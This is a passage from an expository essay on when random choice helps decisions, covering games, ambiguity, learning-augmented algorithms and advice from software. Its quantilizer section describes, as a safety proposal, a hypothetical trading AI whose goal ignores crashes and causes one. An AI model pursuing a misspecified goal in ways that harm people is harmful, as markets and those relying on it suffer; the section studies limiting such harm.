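Each of these overrides seems harmless because, against an attacker who mixes correctly, the guard's average loss is the same at either gate, but the pattern of overrides does damage. She has good reason to override the software if she has private information about tonight, such as having seen men with ladders outside gate A. Gate A's greater value is not a good reason, because the software has already taken it into account.

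To judge the software, the guard's employer would have to check the odds and how closely she followed them, not whether it chose the right gate last night. Over 90 nights she should have watched gate A about 60 times, and a count between 51 and 69 would be unremarkable.

### Hunting by burnt bone

The anthropologist Omar Khayyam Moore argued in 1957 that the Naskapi, an indigenous people of the Labrador peninsula, had found a use for randomness long before game theory. The blog post *Randomization as an advantage in divination* (2019) quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's description of the ritual they used to decide where to hunt caribou. Hunters heated a caribou's shoulder blade over hot coals until it cracked, then read the cracks and burnt spots as a map.

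Cognition and Culture explains that Moore thought the bone helped by keeping hunters from returning too often to their favourite places and using up the game there. It also made their movements harder for caribou to predict and avoid. A hunter who believed the bone could locate caribou would have been wrong, but using it might still have helped him catch more.

This idea is probably mistaken. Vollweiler and Sanchez (1983), in *Divination: "Adaptive" from Whose Perspective?*, argued that the hunters didn't randomise. People generally steer divination towards choices they already favour, and Vollweiler and Sanchez found no evidence from other cultures that random devices had made hunting or farming random. They also disputed that human hunting explained the rise and fall of caribou numbers. Hong (2025), in *Divination*, criticises functional explanations of divination more generally.

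Even if the cracks were random, they would also have had to send hunters in each direction with suitable odds. Nothing about a burnt bone ensures this. At the gates, for example, a fair coin is no better than a fixed plan. To settle the matter, researchers would need records of where the hunters went with and without the bone, and what they caught.

### People who forget

A random choice can also help someone who has no opponent but can't remember what she has done. Zollman retells a puzzle by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997) about an absent-minded professor driving home. She passes two identical barns, and her turn home is after the second. Getting home is worth 3, turning after the first barn is worth 0, and missing both turns is worth 1. When she sees a barn, she can't remember whether she has already passed one.

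Because the barns look the same to her, any fixed rule makes her do the same thing at both. If she always turns she gets 0, and if she never turns she gets 1. If she turns with probability *p* each time, her expected utility is

3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + *p* − 2*p*²

The expected payoff is largest when *p* is 1/4, where it equals 1.125. The proof that a coin can't beat the best fixed plan doesn't apply here, because the professor can't carry out that plan, which is to go straight on at the first barn and turn at the second. Randomising gives her some chance of following it.

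Icard argues that such cases are common, because everyone receives far more information than they can remember. One of his examples, based on work by Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover, applies to someone judging computed advice. Suppose the stock manager's software makes a serious mistake in either 1% or 10% of its recommendations, and the two rates are equally likely. She can remember only whether she currently thinks the software is good.

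Her best fixed rule is to trust the software until its first serious mistake and distrust it from then on. After 100 recommendations, this gives the right verdict about 68% of the time. After 500, it is hardly better than guessing, because even the good software will almost certainly have made a serious mistake by then. She would do better to return to trusting the software at random, with a probability of about 3% after each sound recommendation. Her verdict would then be right about 77% of the time, however long she goes on.

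A manager who keeps a written tally of mistakes can do better than either rule and doesn't need to randomise. The example is still relevant to people who give up on an algorithm after seeing it err. If they have a poor memory and follow a strict rule, they will eventually reject good software along with bad.

Pigeons seem to randomise when a pattern becomes too long to remember. Armando Machado (1993) rewarded them for pecking two keys so that every short sequence of left and right came up equally often. When the sequences were two pecks long, the birds learned to repeat left, left, right, right. When they were three pecks long, the shortest pattern that worked had eight pecks, and no bird learned it. Almost all of them pecked in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from chance, which worked nearly as well as the pattern would have.

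### Raiffa's coin

Ellsberg found that people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. The American decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied in 1961 that they could get rid of the ambiguity with a coin. They should toss it, bet on red if it lands heads, and bet on black if it lands tails. If *r* is the share of red balls in the unknown urn, the chance of winning is

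½*r* + ½(1 − *r*) = ½

The unknown *r* cancels out, so the bet is as good as one on the urn with 50 of each colour. Raiffa tried the argument on his students, as Ellsberg reports in *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision* (2001), the published version of Ellsberg's 1962 doctoral thesis. A student might at first offer $35 to bet on a colour of their choice from the known urn but only $5 for the unknown one. After Raiffa explained the coin, most eventually offered the same for both.

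Flipping a coin to choose between red and black helps someone who won't settle on one probability and judges each bet by the worst chance of winning she considers plausible. Suppose she thinks that between 25 and 75 of the urn's 100 balls are red and the rest are black. At worst, a bet on red has a 25% chance of winning, and so does a bet on black. If she lets the coin pick the color, her chance is 50% however many red balls there are. Someone who thinks red and black equally likely gains nothing from the coin, because she already puts her chance of winning at one half.

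The proof fails here because neither bet has one definite value. The worst urn for red is the best urn for black, so combining the two bets and then finding the worst case gives a better result than finding each bet's worst case separately.

A random choice is better than any fixed one only when the options do badly in different circumstances. In the stock manager's original problem, ordering 250 units earned $500 whether demand was high or low, while ordering 400 earned only $350 if demand was low. Choosing between the two at random earns less than $500 on average when demand is low, so a manager who cares only about the worst case should order 250.

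### After the coin has landed

Once the coin lands heads, the gambler is betting on red from an urn she knows almost nothing about. She was trying to avoid this bet, and its worst-case chance of winning is again 25%. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) point out in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* that she will want to keep tossing the coin, and may end up betting on the known urn after all.

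Someone who decides by coin toss will sometimes see the result and wish she had taken the other option directly. In Zollman's example, a traveller chooses between a fast route with a tight connection and a slow, safer one, knowing only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%. Suppose the worst-case value is 0.30 for the fast route, 0.32 for the slow route and 0.46 for a coin toss between them. If she tosses the coin and gets the fast route, she now has the option she ranks lowest. She would have preferred a friend to toss the coin and not tell her the result, which is odd, since free information is usually worth having.

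Ellsberg had two replies to this argument. The first was that people couldn't use a coin toss to choose a colour in his original questions, which asked them to compare a bet on red from one urn with a bet on red from the other. He guessed that Raiffa's students would go back to offering about $5 if they could bet only on red.

Ellsberg's second reply was to the statistician John Pratt, who thought that anyone who let a toss choose their colour in a bet on the unknown urn would pay to get out of the bet after the toss. Ellsberg said he wouldn't. He knew the toss could equally well have given him the other colour, so he still regarded his chance of winning as a definite one half. He might even pay more for a bet chosen this way than for the same bet from someone whose reasons he didn't know.

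Ellsberg's attitude would let him keep to the plan, but it is hard to justify. After heads, a black ball no longer wins him anything, and he has learned nothing about the urn from the toss. If ambiguity was a good reason to avoid a bet on red before the toss, it seems equally good afterwards.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, suggests that people can reasonably look at the coin toss in two ways. They can see a 50% chance of winning whichever colour of ball is drawn, or an ambiguous bet whichever way the coin lands. The second view makes more sense if someone draws the ball after the toss.

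Saito's model gives the first view a weight δ between 0 and 1, which represents how far a person believes that the coin removes the ambiguity. For the gambler who thinks there are between 25 and 75 red balls, the coin toss is worth

δ × 50% + (1 − δ) × 25%

If δ is 1, she accepts Raiffa's argument completely, and if δ is 0, the coin is useless to her. If δ is 0.5, the toss is as good to her as a known 37.5% chance. The model doesn't determine which δ is correct, and Saito regards both views as legitimate.

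Kuzmics and colleagues tested what people do when a third party tosses the coin and places the bet for them, so they cannot toss again. Participants could bet on white from an urn with 49 white balls out of 100, or on green or yellow from an urn with an unknown mixture of the two. Some could also choose to let a coin toss decide between green and yellow. The toss came after the draw, so this bet had a 50% chance of winning whichever color was drawn.

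Some participants first watched a video that explained Raiffa's argument. Others watched that video and a second one, which explained that neither side of the coin gives a known chance of winning.

| | Bet on white, no coin on offer | Bet on white, coin on offer | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Raiffa's argument only | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% | 55% |

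Without a video, most people ignored the coin. They seem to have missed its advantage rather than rejected it, because the explanation more than doubled the share who chose it. But more than half of the people who had to imagine a coin bet on white after both videos, perhaps because they didn't trust themselves to follow an imaginary toss.

The groups had only 44 to 60 people each. The changes were less certain when no coin was offered, and the difference there between no video and both videos could easily be due to chance. Betting on white also lowered people's chance of winning by just one percentage point, so they had little reason to think hard. In other experiments, including one by Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler (2011), few people strictly preferred to randomise. Raiffa's coin is a sound hedge for someone who is bound by the result, but most people don't seem to want it until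 somebody explains it.

### Picking and further thought

Many decisions have no best option. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. People choose when they have a reason to prefer one option, and pick when they want one of several things but have no reason to prefer any one of them, as with identical cans of soup on a shelf.

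When two options are tied, choosing at random is harmless, but the tie gives no reason to do it. A shopper choosing between two equally good cans of soup can just take the nearest one. If she tossed a coin, she would have to make an extra choice first, which is which can to call heads.

Some options are hard to compare without being equally good. Suppose a student can't decide between medicine and engineering. A $100 scholarship for medicine would decide it if the two were exactly tied, but it probably wouldn't, because the careers offer different things and the student has no common scale for comparing them.

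Zollman describes a traveller torn between his family and his career. A late flight gives him the morning at home but may make him miss a talk, while an early flight gets him to the talk but loses him the morning. In the simplest version, if *w* is the weight he should give his career, the early flight is worth *w* and the late one 1 − *w*. Tossing a fair coin has an expected value of one half whatever *w* is. This is Raiffa's calculation with an unknown value in place of an unknown urn. It has the same weakness, because after the toss the traveller has a flight that may be worth nothing by the standard that matters most.

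Repeatedly tossing a coin between such options can also do harm. Someone who can't rank teaching against banking might leave a teaching job for a bank after one toss, and after another leave the bank for a teaching job that pays less than her first. She couldn't rank the options at either toss, but she has ended up with a clearly worse job than the one she started with.

Often one option is better, but finding out which would cost more than it saves. Suppose the stock manager can buy paper bags from either of two suppliers, whose prices differ by no more than $20 a year. If she flips a coin, she has a 50% chance of picking the more expensive supplier, so she loses at most $10 a year on average. Spending an afternoon comparing price lists would cost the shop more than that. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that for every random method there is a better one that isn't random but takes more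 thought. Icard replies that people sometimes have to act before they can do the extra thinking, and should then take the best option they have found so far, even if that is to choose at random.

The time and effort that thinking takes are a reason to use a quick method, though, and flipping a coin is only one such method. The manager could just as well pick the first supplier in the directory.

### Neurath and the limits of reason

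The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath thought drawing lots had the further advantage of honesty. His 1913 lecture, *The Lost Wanderers of Descartes and the Auxiliary Motive*, appears in English in his *Philosophical Papers 1913–1946* (1983). The title refers to René Descartes's advice that travellers lost in a forest should walk as straight as they can in one direction, even one chosen by chance, because they will then at least get somewhere.

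Descartes meant this as a rule for practical life, but Neurath applied it to science as well. According to Stoeltzner's *An Auxiliary Motive for Buridan's Ass* (2001), Neurath held that two or more alternatives can be equally rational, and that a rational person should then choose by an "auxiliary motive", ultimately a coin toss. He called the refusal to admit that reason cannot settle the choice "pseudorationalism". A pseudorationalist keeps looking for a decisive argument, or persuades himself that he has found one.

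An auxiliary motive adds nothing to what a person knows about the question. *Otto Neurath 1913–1915* (2001), by the same author, lists coins and dice as the purest examples, but voting, instinct and analogy can also serve. One of its cases is the long dispute over whether light consists of waves or particles. When the evidence supported two theories equally, a physicist could adopt one by lot and continue working.

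Instinct ends hesitation as well as a coin does, and sometimes it reflects real information. But it is easy to mistake a hunch for evidence, while someone who draws lots should know that the result has no bearing on which option is better. Even so, people in Douneva and colleagues' backpack experiment seemed to treat a coin flip that agreed with their guess as confirmation of it.

The travellers in the forest should toss only once, to choose a direction, and then keep to it. If they walk 100 stretches of 100 metres in a straight line, they will end up 10 kilometres away. If they choose a new direction at random after each stretch, they will typically end up only about 1 kilometre from where they started, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of stretches.

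In *Solomonic Judgements* (1989), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the word "hyperrationality" for seeking the best decision while ignoring the drawbacks of the search itself. His main example was child custody. Courts try to work out which parent would be better for the child, but when both are fit, nobody can reliably predict this. Meanwhile, the parents spend months collecting evidence against each other, which may hurt the child more than either decision would. Elster therefore took seriously the idea of tossing a coin.

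A court could also end such disputes quickly with a fixed rule, such as giving custody to the parent who has done most of the caring. Unlike a coin toss, that rule would use relevant information, but parents could still fight over who had done most of the caring, which a toss would avoid. The case for a toss is strongest when the remaining differences between the parents are small and the fight over them would be bitter. Elster thought people resist deciding by chance because they prefer "the rituals of reason" to accepting reason's limits, a phrase that Bouacida and Foucart later used as a title.

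### Does a coin evade responsibility?

Many people feel that someone who tosses a coin is avoiding a decision she ought to make. The economist Robert Aumann found it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on a coin toss. The objection is sometimes right. A doctor who tosses a coin to choose between two drugs without reading the patient's allergy record has neglected her duty, even if she happens to pick the safe one.

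Her fault is that she put a dangerous option into the draw when she could easily have found out about the danger. A person who randomises still decides which options to include, what odds to give them and when to stop looking for reasons, and she can answer for those decisions. Randomising conceals a bad choice if any possible result is one she couldn't defend choosing directly. Otherwise, it is hard to see what she is evading.

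The guard needs a slightly different test. On a third of nights she leaves the more valuable gate unguarded, which would be indefensible if she did it every night. She can defend the plan, and more easily if she wrote down the odds before rolling the die. Otherwise, if an attack on gate A succeeds, her employer can't tell whether she was following a sound random plan or being careless.

Choosing directly doesn't guarantee responsibility either. Most of Keren and Teigen's students who refused to toss a coin for the hospital bed gave it to the younger patient. If the arguments for the two patients were equal, something else decided the choice, and the students may not have known what it was. In that case, tossing a coin would at least have made it clear that the arguments didn't favor either patient.

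People who follow a coin may still find the consequences harder to live with. Romain Ligneul, who had tried the method on important decisions, warned in a comment on Cognition and Culture that when things go badly, a person may be unable to accept the result either as fate or as her own mistake. When things go well, she may feel she doesn't deserve the credit. This is a reason to be cautious about making decisions about one's own life by coin toss, even when no option is better than the others.

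## Does randomising protect against bad advice?

The guard at the two gates randomises because an attacker may anticipate her plan. Most people with computed advice face no attacker, but someone who has no idea how good the advice is can plan as if an opponent were choosing whether to make it right or wrong. A mixed strategy then protects that person in the same way as it protects the guard.

Take a surgeon whose software recommends an operation. If she follows the advice and it is wrong, the patient ends up 6 units worse off than with the best choice. If she ignores the advice and it is right, the patient ends up 3 units worse off.

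| Regret | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it | 0 | 6 |
| Ignore it | 3 | 0 |

Her largest possible regret is 6 if she always follows the advice and 3 if she always ignores it. If she follows it with probability *p*, her expected regret is 3(1 − *p*) when the advice is right and 6*p* when it is wrong. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at *p* = 1/3, where both are 2. She could do this by rolling a die and following the advice only on a one or a two.

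The cap of 2 is an average over rolls of the die. In any single case she has a one in three chance of following the advice, and if she follows it and it is wrong, the patient suffers the full 6.

A Bayesian, who assigns a probability *a* to the advice being right, gains nothing by rolling the die. Following the advice has an expected regret of 6(1 − *a*), and ignoring it has an expected regret of 3*a*. It is therefore better to follow the advice when *a* is above 2/3 and to ignore it when *a* is below 2/3.

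| Probability that the advice is right | Always follow | Always ignore | Follow with probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 2.7 | 2 |

The die protects the surgeon from picking the worse of the two fixed choices. If she follows the software because she thinks it is right 90% of the time, and the true figure is 30%, her average regret is 4.2 instead of the 0.6 she expected. With the die, it would have been 2 at either probability. A Bayesian who knows the true probability has an average regret of at most 2. By the minimax theorem, this maximum equals the die's average regret.

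When a compromise is possible, randomising may be unnecessary. In the stock manager's original problem, wrongly following the software cost $150 and wrongly ignoring it cost $300. By the same calculation, she can cap her expected regret at $100 by ordering 400 units with probability 2/3 and 250 otherwise. But if she orders 350, her regret is exactly $100 whether demand turns out to be 250 or 400, so she gets the same protection without relying on chance.

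### Renting or buying with a doubtful forecast

Computer scientists have studied the problem of a skier who must decide each day whether to rent skis for 1 or buy them for *b*, without knowing how many days she will ski. A company faces a similar problem when it chooses between paying for cloud servers as it uses them and reserving them for a year.

A rule's competitive ratio is the highest possible ratio of what someone using it pays to the least she could have paid if she had known the future. Suppose skis cost 100 to buy and 1 a day to rent. If a skier rents for 99 days and buys on the 100th, she pays at most 199, when she could have bought skis on the first day for 100. Her ratio is just under 2, and no fixed rule does better. If she picks the day of purchase at random with the right odds, her average cost is at most about 1.58 times the least she could have paid.

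Now she gets a forecast of how many days she will ski. If she trusts it completely, then when the forecast is 100 days or more she buys skis on the first day, and otherwise she always rents. If the forecast is right, she spends as little as possible. But if the forecast is under 100 days and she keeps skiing for years, she can overspend on rentals without limit.

Two numbers describe how well a rule handles a forecast that may be wrong. Consistency is the rule's competitive ratio when the forecast is perfect, and robustness is its worst ratio across all forecasts. Both measure cost here, so lower is better. A rule that always trusts the forecast has a consistency of 1 and no finite robustness.

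Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, give a fixed rule with a trust setting, λ, between 0 and 1. A lower λ means more trust. If the forecast is for at least *b* days, the skier buys on day λ*b*, and if it is for fewer, she waits until day *b*/λ (rounding both up to whole days). The rule has

consistency = 1 + λ

robustness = 1 + 1/λ

When skis cost 100 and λ is 0.5, she buys on day 50 if the forecast is for a long season, paying 49 in rent and 100 for the skis. If the season is long, her total of 149 is about 1.5 times the best cost, which is 100. If it ends on day 50, she has paid about 3 times the 50 that renting throughout would have cost. If the forecast is for a short season, she waits until day 200 to buy. If she is still skiing then, she pays 299 in total, again about 3 times the best cost.

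This rule does much worse when the season ends on one particular day than on any other. After a long forecast, that is the day she buys. Kumar and colleagues' second rule removes this weakness by drawing the buying day at random. After a long forecast, she picks a day from 1 to 50, with later days somewhat more likely (about 1.5% for day 1 and 2.5% for day 50). After a short forecast, she does the same with days 1 to 200.

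These odds work like the guard's. If the season ends on any of the first 50 days after a long forecast, her average cost is the same multiple of the best cost, about 2.53. If the season is long, as forecast, she pays about 127 on average, compared with 149 under the fixed rule. The general formulas are

consistency = λ / (1 − e^(−λ))

robustness = (1 + 1/*b*) / (1 − e^(−(λ − 1/*b*)))

The robustness formula comes from the corrected 2024 version of the paper. The 2018 conference version had 1 in the numerator instead of 1 + 1/*b*, which made the guarantee look slightly stronger than it was. When skis cost 100 and λ is 0.5, the corrected formula gives 2.61 and the old one gives 2.58. The difference shrinks towards zero as *b* grows. Several later papers still use the old formula.

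| Rule, for large *b* | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the forecast completely | 1 | No limit |
| Ignore it, buy on a fixed day | 2 | 2 |
| Ignore it, buy on a random day | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Fixed rule, λ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Random rule, λ = 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.54 |

At the same setting, the random rule has better guarantees than the fixed one whether the forecast is right or wrong. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) shows more generally that the random rule can match any fixed rule's robustness and have better consistency, even if the fixed rule uses much more detailed advice than a forecast.

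Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, proved that neither rule's trade-off can be improved for large *b*. If a skier uses a fixed rule and never wants to pay more than twice the best cost, a forecast therefore doesn't improve her guarantees, because her consistency must also be 2. If she randomises, she can keep her average cost within the same limit and have a consistency of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39.

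The random rule does worse in some seasons. When a forecast of a short season is right, someone using the fixed rule rents throughout and wastes nothing, while someone using the random rule pays about 15% too much on average because she sometimes buys. The random rule's guarantees also apply only to averages. If the forecast is long but the season lasts a single day, she has a 1.5% chance of having bought skis that morning and paid 100 times what she needed to. Under the fixed rule she never pays more than about 3 times the lowest possible cost. Someone who can't afford one very bad result may reasonably prefer the fixed rule.

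She also needs a coin or die that she can trust. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that an adversary may have tampered with the advice but not with the random numbers. If the same software supplies both, a single fault or attacker could corrupt both. The protection also fails if the length of the season depends on the day she drew, just as the guard's mixture fails if the attacker can see what the guard rolled.

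### Taking an offer or waiting for a better one

The skier wanted to keep her costs down. Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi (2026), in *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction*, instead study someone who wants the largest offer she can get. Offers arrive one at a time, and she has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. She knows how likely offers of each size are, but not which will arrive. The paper compares her with a "prophet" who sees every offer in advance and takes the best one.

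A classical rule is to accept the first offer that exceeds half of the average best offer. Someone who uses it earns, on average, at least half as much as the prophet, and no rule can guarantee more. Consistency and robustness are now measured as shares of the prophet's earnings, so higher is better.

Suppose a dealer offers a woman $1,000 for a painting. There is a 1% chance that a museum will offer her $100,000 tomorrow, and otherwise she will get no offer. She earns $1,000 on average whether she sells to the dealer or waits. The prophet, who knows whether the museum will make an offer, waits only when it will, and earns $1,990 on average.

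Software now predicts whether the museum will make an offer. If she follows the predictions and they are always right, she earns $1,990 on average, the same as the prophet. If they are always wrong, she waits for the museum when it won't make an offer and sells to the dealer when it will, so her average falls to $10.

The two averages add up to $2,000, and they do so for every way of using the predictions. She could follow them half of the time, or only when they favour the dealer, and whatever she gained when they were right she would lose when they were wrong. As the museum's offer becomes rarer and larger, the prophet's average approaches $2,000. Brüstle and colleagues use this to prove that if predictions can be wrong in any way at all, then for every method

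consistency + robustness ≤ 1

A coin is enough to reach this limit. With probability *p*, she takes whichever offer the software predicts will be highest, and otherwise she uses the classical rule. This gives

consistency = *p* + (1 − *p*)/2

robustness = (1 − *p*)/2

If she flips a fair coin to decide whether to trust the predictions, she can count on 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the prophet's earnings when they are right. If they are as bad as possible, she may earn nothing when she trusts them, so she can count on only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If she never trusts them, she can count on 0.5 in both cases.

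So each gain in consistency brings an equal loss of robustness. The coin toss protects her only because she ignores the predictions half of the time. The proof shows that no cleverer method has better guarantees, but not that she needs a coin to reach the limit.

She can do much better if she knows something about how the predictions go wrong. Suppose the software predicts the value of the best offer and never overestimates it. She can then set a minimum price in advance and accept the first offer that is at least as high as both that price and the prediction. With the right minimum, this fixed rule guarantees 0.75 when the prediction is perfect, the same as the coin, and 0.5 when the prediction is far too low, compared with the coin's 0.25.

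If the software sometimes overestimates, but never by more than 25%, she can divide its predictions by 1.25 and use the same rule with slightly weaker guarantees. The stock manager could check her software's old forecasts for a similar limit on how far they were too high. Knowing that limit may help her more than randomising.

### Advice that comes every week

Someone who gets advice repeatedly can learn from its mistakes. But an adversary who knows her learning rule can exploit it if it doesn't involve chance.

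Suppose the manager has two advisers, her software and an experienced colleague, who disagree every week about whether to stock up for a promotion. If she chooses between them by a fixed rule, such as following whoever has made fewer mistakes so far, an adversary who knows the rule can predict her choice and make that adviser wrong every week. After 100 weeks, she has made 100 mistakes. Exactly one adviser was wrong each week, so the two have made 100 mistakes between them, and the better one has made at most 50. She would have made at most half as many mistakes if she had happened to pick that adviser at the start and never switched.

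Randomising prevents this. In Hedge, a method the computer scientists Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire described in 1997, each adviser starts with a weight of 1. Whenever an adviser is wrong, the manager multiplies that adviser's weight by e^(−η), where η is a small number that sets how fast she learns. Each week she picks an adviser at random, with probability proportional to weight.

For two advisers and 100 weeks, the best η is about 0.235, so each mistake cuts an adviser's weight by about 21%. If the software has made 5 mistakes so far and the colleague 10, the software's weight is about 3.2 times the colleague's, and she follows the software with about 76% probability.

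Her regret is now the number of mistakes she makes beyond those of the best adviser. With *N* advisers and *T* rounds, and η set to √(8 ln *N* / *T*), her expected regret is at most

√(*T* ln *N* / 2)

The proof tracks the total of all the weights. This total starts at *N* and can never fall below the best adviser's own weight, which is e^(−η*L*) if that adviser makes *L* mistakes. But every mistake the manager is likely to make shrinks the total, because she is likely to be wrong only when advisers with much of the weight are wrong. If *M* is her expected number of mistakes, the total ends up no higher than *N* × e^(−η*M* + η²*T*/8). Putting the two limits together gives

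*M* − *L* ≤ ln *N* / η + η*T* / 8

The first term is the loss from learning slowly, and the second is the loss from overreacting. The chosen η makes the two terms equal, and their sum is the bound.

For two advisers over 100 weeks, the bound is about 5.9. Against the adversary who made her wrong 100 times, she now expects at most about 56 mistakes. The bound grows slowly as advisers are added, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. With ten advisers, it is about 10.7.

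The guarantee is relative to the best adviser, so it doesn't protect her if all the advisers are bad. It also assumes that she finds out each week how every adviser would have done, which the doctor who overruled recommendations for a biopsy did not. Other methods can handle missing feedback, but their guarantees are weaker.

If the advisers recommend quantities, and larger misses cost at least proportionally more, she again doesn't need to randomise. She can order the weighted average of their recommendations each week, and the same bound applies without depending on luck.

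*A Switching Framework for Online Interval Scheduling with Predictions* (Antoniadis, Shahheidar and colleagues, 2025) compares switching and mixing for another repeated decision, like that of someone who rents out a hall and has to accept or reject each request on the spot. She wants to fill as many hours as possible, and software predicts which requests belong to the best schedule.

Their simplest rule involves no chance. She follows the software until she can be certain that its predictions aren't perfect, and then switches permanently to a standard method that ignores them. If the software is perfect, she gets the best possible schedule. Otherwise,

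best possible hours ≤ θ × her hours + 2 × longest booking

where θ is the standard method's own competitive ratio. The software's mistakes therefore cost her at most twice the longest booking on top of what she would have risked anyway.

Like the manager who distrusts her software after its first serious mistake, she may abandon good software, here after even a small error.

Antoniadis and colleagues' random alternative avoids this. She works out what the software and a simple greedy method would each do with a request. If they agree, she does what they recommend, provided the hall is still free. If they disagree, she accepts with a probability that depends on which one recommends accepting. Her guarantee declines gradually as the predictions get worse, but it starts much lower. With both probabilities at one half, perfect predictions guarantee her only a quarter of the best possible hours,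 whereas the switching rule would give her all of them.

### Advice with a doubtful goal

Software that predicts well can still give bad advice if it ranks options by the wrong goal. The manager could correct for her software's wrong cost for leftover units because she knew about it, but she couldn't correct for a cost that nobody had thought of.

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit the damage AI systems can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gave the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market in its announcement *New paper* (2015). If the system's goal contains nothing about market crashes, the most profitable plan it finds might cause one.

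Taylor's alternative starts with a range of actions that people trust, such as those a competent person would be likely to take, and the usual probability of each. The system ranks these actions by its own measure of expected utility and keeps the best fraction, *q*. It then picks one at random, in proportion to their usual probabilities. Taylor called such a system a quantilizer.

A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 is at most ten times as likely to take any given action as the trusted person would be. So if *c*(*x*) is the harm done by action *x*, and is never negative, then

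expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the trusted range

This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or why.

Suppose experienced stock managers are equally likely to place any of 1,000 orders. One of these orders would ruin the shop's relationship with its main supplier, costing the shop $10,000. If the managers choose as usual, the expected harm is $10. The software's goal leaves out relationships with suppliers, and the software happens to rank the ruinous order first.

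| How the order is chosen | Chance of the ruinous order | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Managers choose as usual | 0.1% | $10 |
| Random pick from the top 10% | 1% | $100 |
| Random pick from the top 1% | 10% | $1,000 |
| The top-ranked order | 100% | $10,000 |

The optimizer's curse makes the top-ranked option especially suspect, and it applies to mistakes in the goal as well as errors in the estimates. The manager can pick at random from the top 10%, which gives up some of the software's skill in return for a limit on harm. Taylor proved that no other method gets more expected utility under the same kind of limit.

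How well the limit protects against harm depends on the trusted range. *When to use quantilization* explains the underlying assumption that people may leave some failures out of a goal, but not mistakes they often make themselves. If experienced managers regularly caused $500 of harm that the software ignored, a limit of ten times that would protect little. And if the range includes only cautious orders, the quantilizer will never find an unusual order that is much better.

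Repetition is another problem. Suppose serious harm occurs only if the shop places the ruinous order twice in a row, perhaps because the supplier forgives the first one. The managers would place two ruinous orders in one pair in a million. A quantilizer that picks separately each time from the top 10% would do so in one pair in 10,000, or 100 times as often. If the harm required three ruinous orders in a row, the factor would be 1,000. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and also where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad expected results.

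Before choosing at random from the software's highly ranked options, a person who doubts its advice should remove any that a sensible person would almost never choose. Otherwise, she may only be choosing among several ways of exploiting the same mistake in the software's goal.

### What does the protection cost?

The main objection to all these methods is that they increase regret when the advice is usually good. If the surgeon's software is right 95% of the time, following it has an average regret of 0.3, while rolling the die has an average regret of 2. She would accept nearly seven times as much regret to protect herself against bad advice that she rarely gets.

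The skier has the same problem. At λ = 0.5, she can pay up to 27% more than she needs to, even if every forecast is perfect. Wei and Zhang's proof means that no rule can avoid this without weakening the guarantee for bad forecasts.

Real forecasts are almost never perfect, and Benomar and Perchet (2025) show in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that some rules with the best possible combination of consistency and robustness are brittle, meaning that even the smallest forecast error can reduce their guarantee to the worst case.

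For example, a seller might see prices one at a time, each between $1 and $100, and have a forecast of the highest. A rule by Sun and colleagues (2021) can be set to guarantee her half of the highest price if the forecast is perfect, and 2% of it whatever the forecast. With this setting, she waits for a price of at least $50 whenever the forecast is $50 or more. If the forecast is $50 and the highest price turns out to be $49.99, she rejects it and has to take the last price. If that price is $1, the one-cent error in the forecast has cost her $48.99.

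Benomar and Perchet address this by randomising the price at which she sells. In one version, she draws it from between about $30 and $50, with lower prices slightly more likely. When the highest price is $49.99, she now gets at least $39 on average. In return, her guarantee falls from 50% of the highest price to about 39% for a perfect forecast, and from 2% to 1.6% for the worst forecasts. Here randomising protects her against small errors, which are much more common than disastrous ones.

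The objection is weaker for someone who has a rough idea of how good the advice is, because she can choose how much protection to buy. Benomar and Perchet analyse a skier whose forecast is on the correct side of *b* with probability *Q*, however long the season is. If she always buys by the time she has paid *b* in rent, and earlier when the forecast is for a long season, the best trust setting keeps her average cost within

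(3 − *Q*)/2 + ½√((1 − *Q*)(1 + 3*Q*))

times the best cost. For *Q* = 0.9 this is about 1.35, and for *Q* = 0.99 about 1.10. So the cost of protection falls as the forecasts improve. With skis at 100 and *Q* at 0.9, she would buy after about 28 days when the forecast is for a long season. If she has overestimated the forecasts, she can still never pay more than about 4.5 times the best cost.

Surprisingly, the formula gives about 1.81 for *Q* = 0.5, which is better than the 2 she could guarantee with a fixed rule and no forecast. A forecast that is right half the time contains no information about the season, but she can use it as a coin flip. She could do better still, getting 1.58, by ignoring the forecast and picking a day at random with the right odds.

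Some protection against bad advice can also require only a small sacrifice when the advice is good. Angelopoulos and colleagues study the problem of packing items into as few boxes as possible when the items arrive one at a time. If the packer relies on advice as heavily as their method allows, she needs at most 1.5 times the best possible number of boxes when the advice is right, and up to 6 times when it is wrong. If she accepts a limit of 1.55 times when the advice is right, the limit when it is wrong falls to 5.1. The method is a fixed rule, so protecting against bad advice doesn't always require chance.

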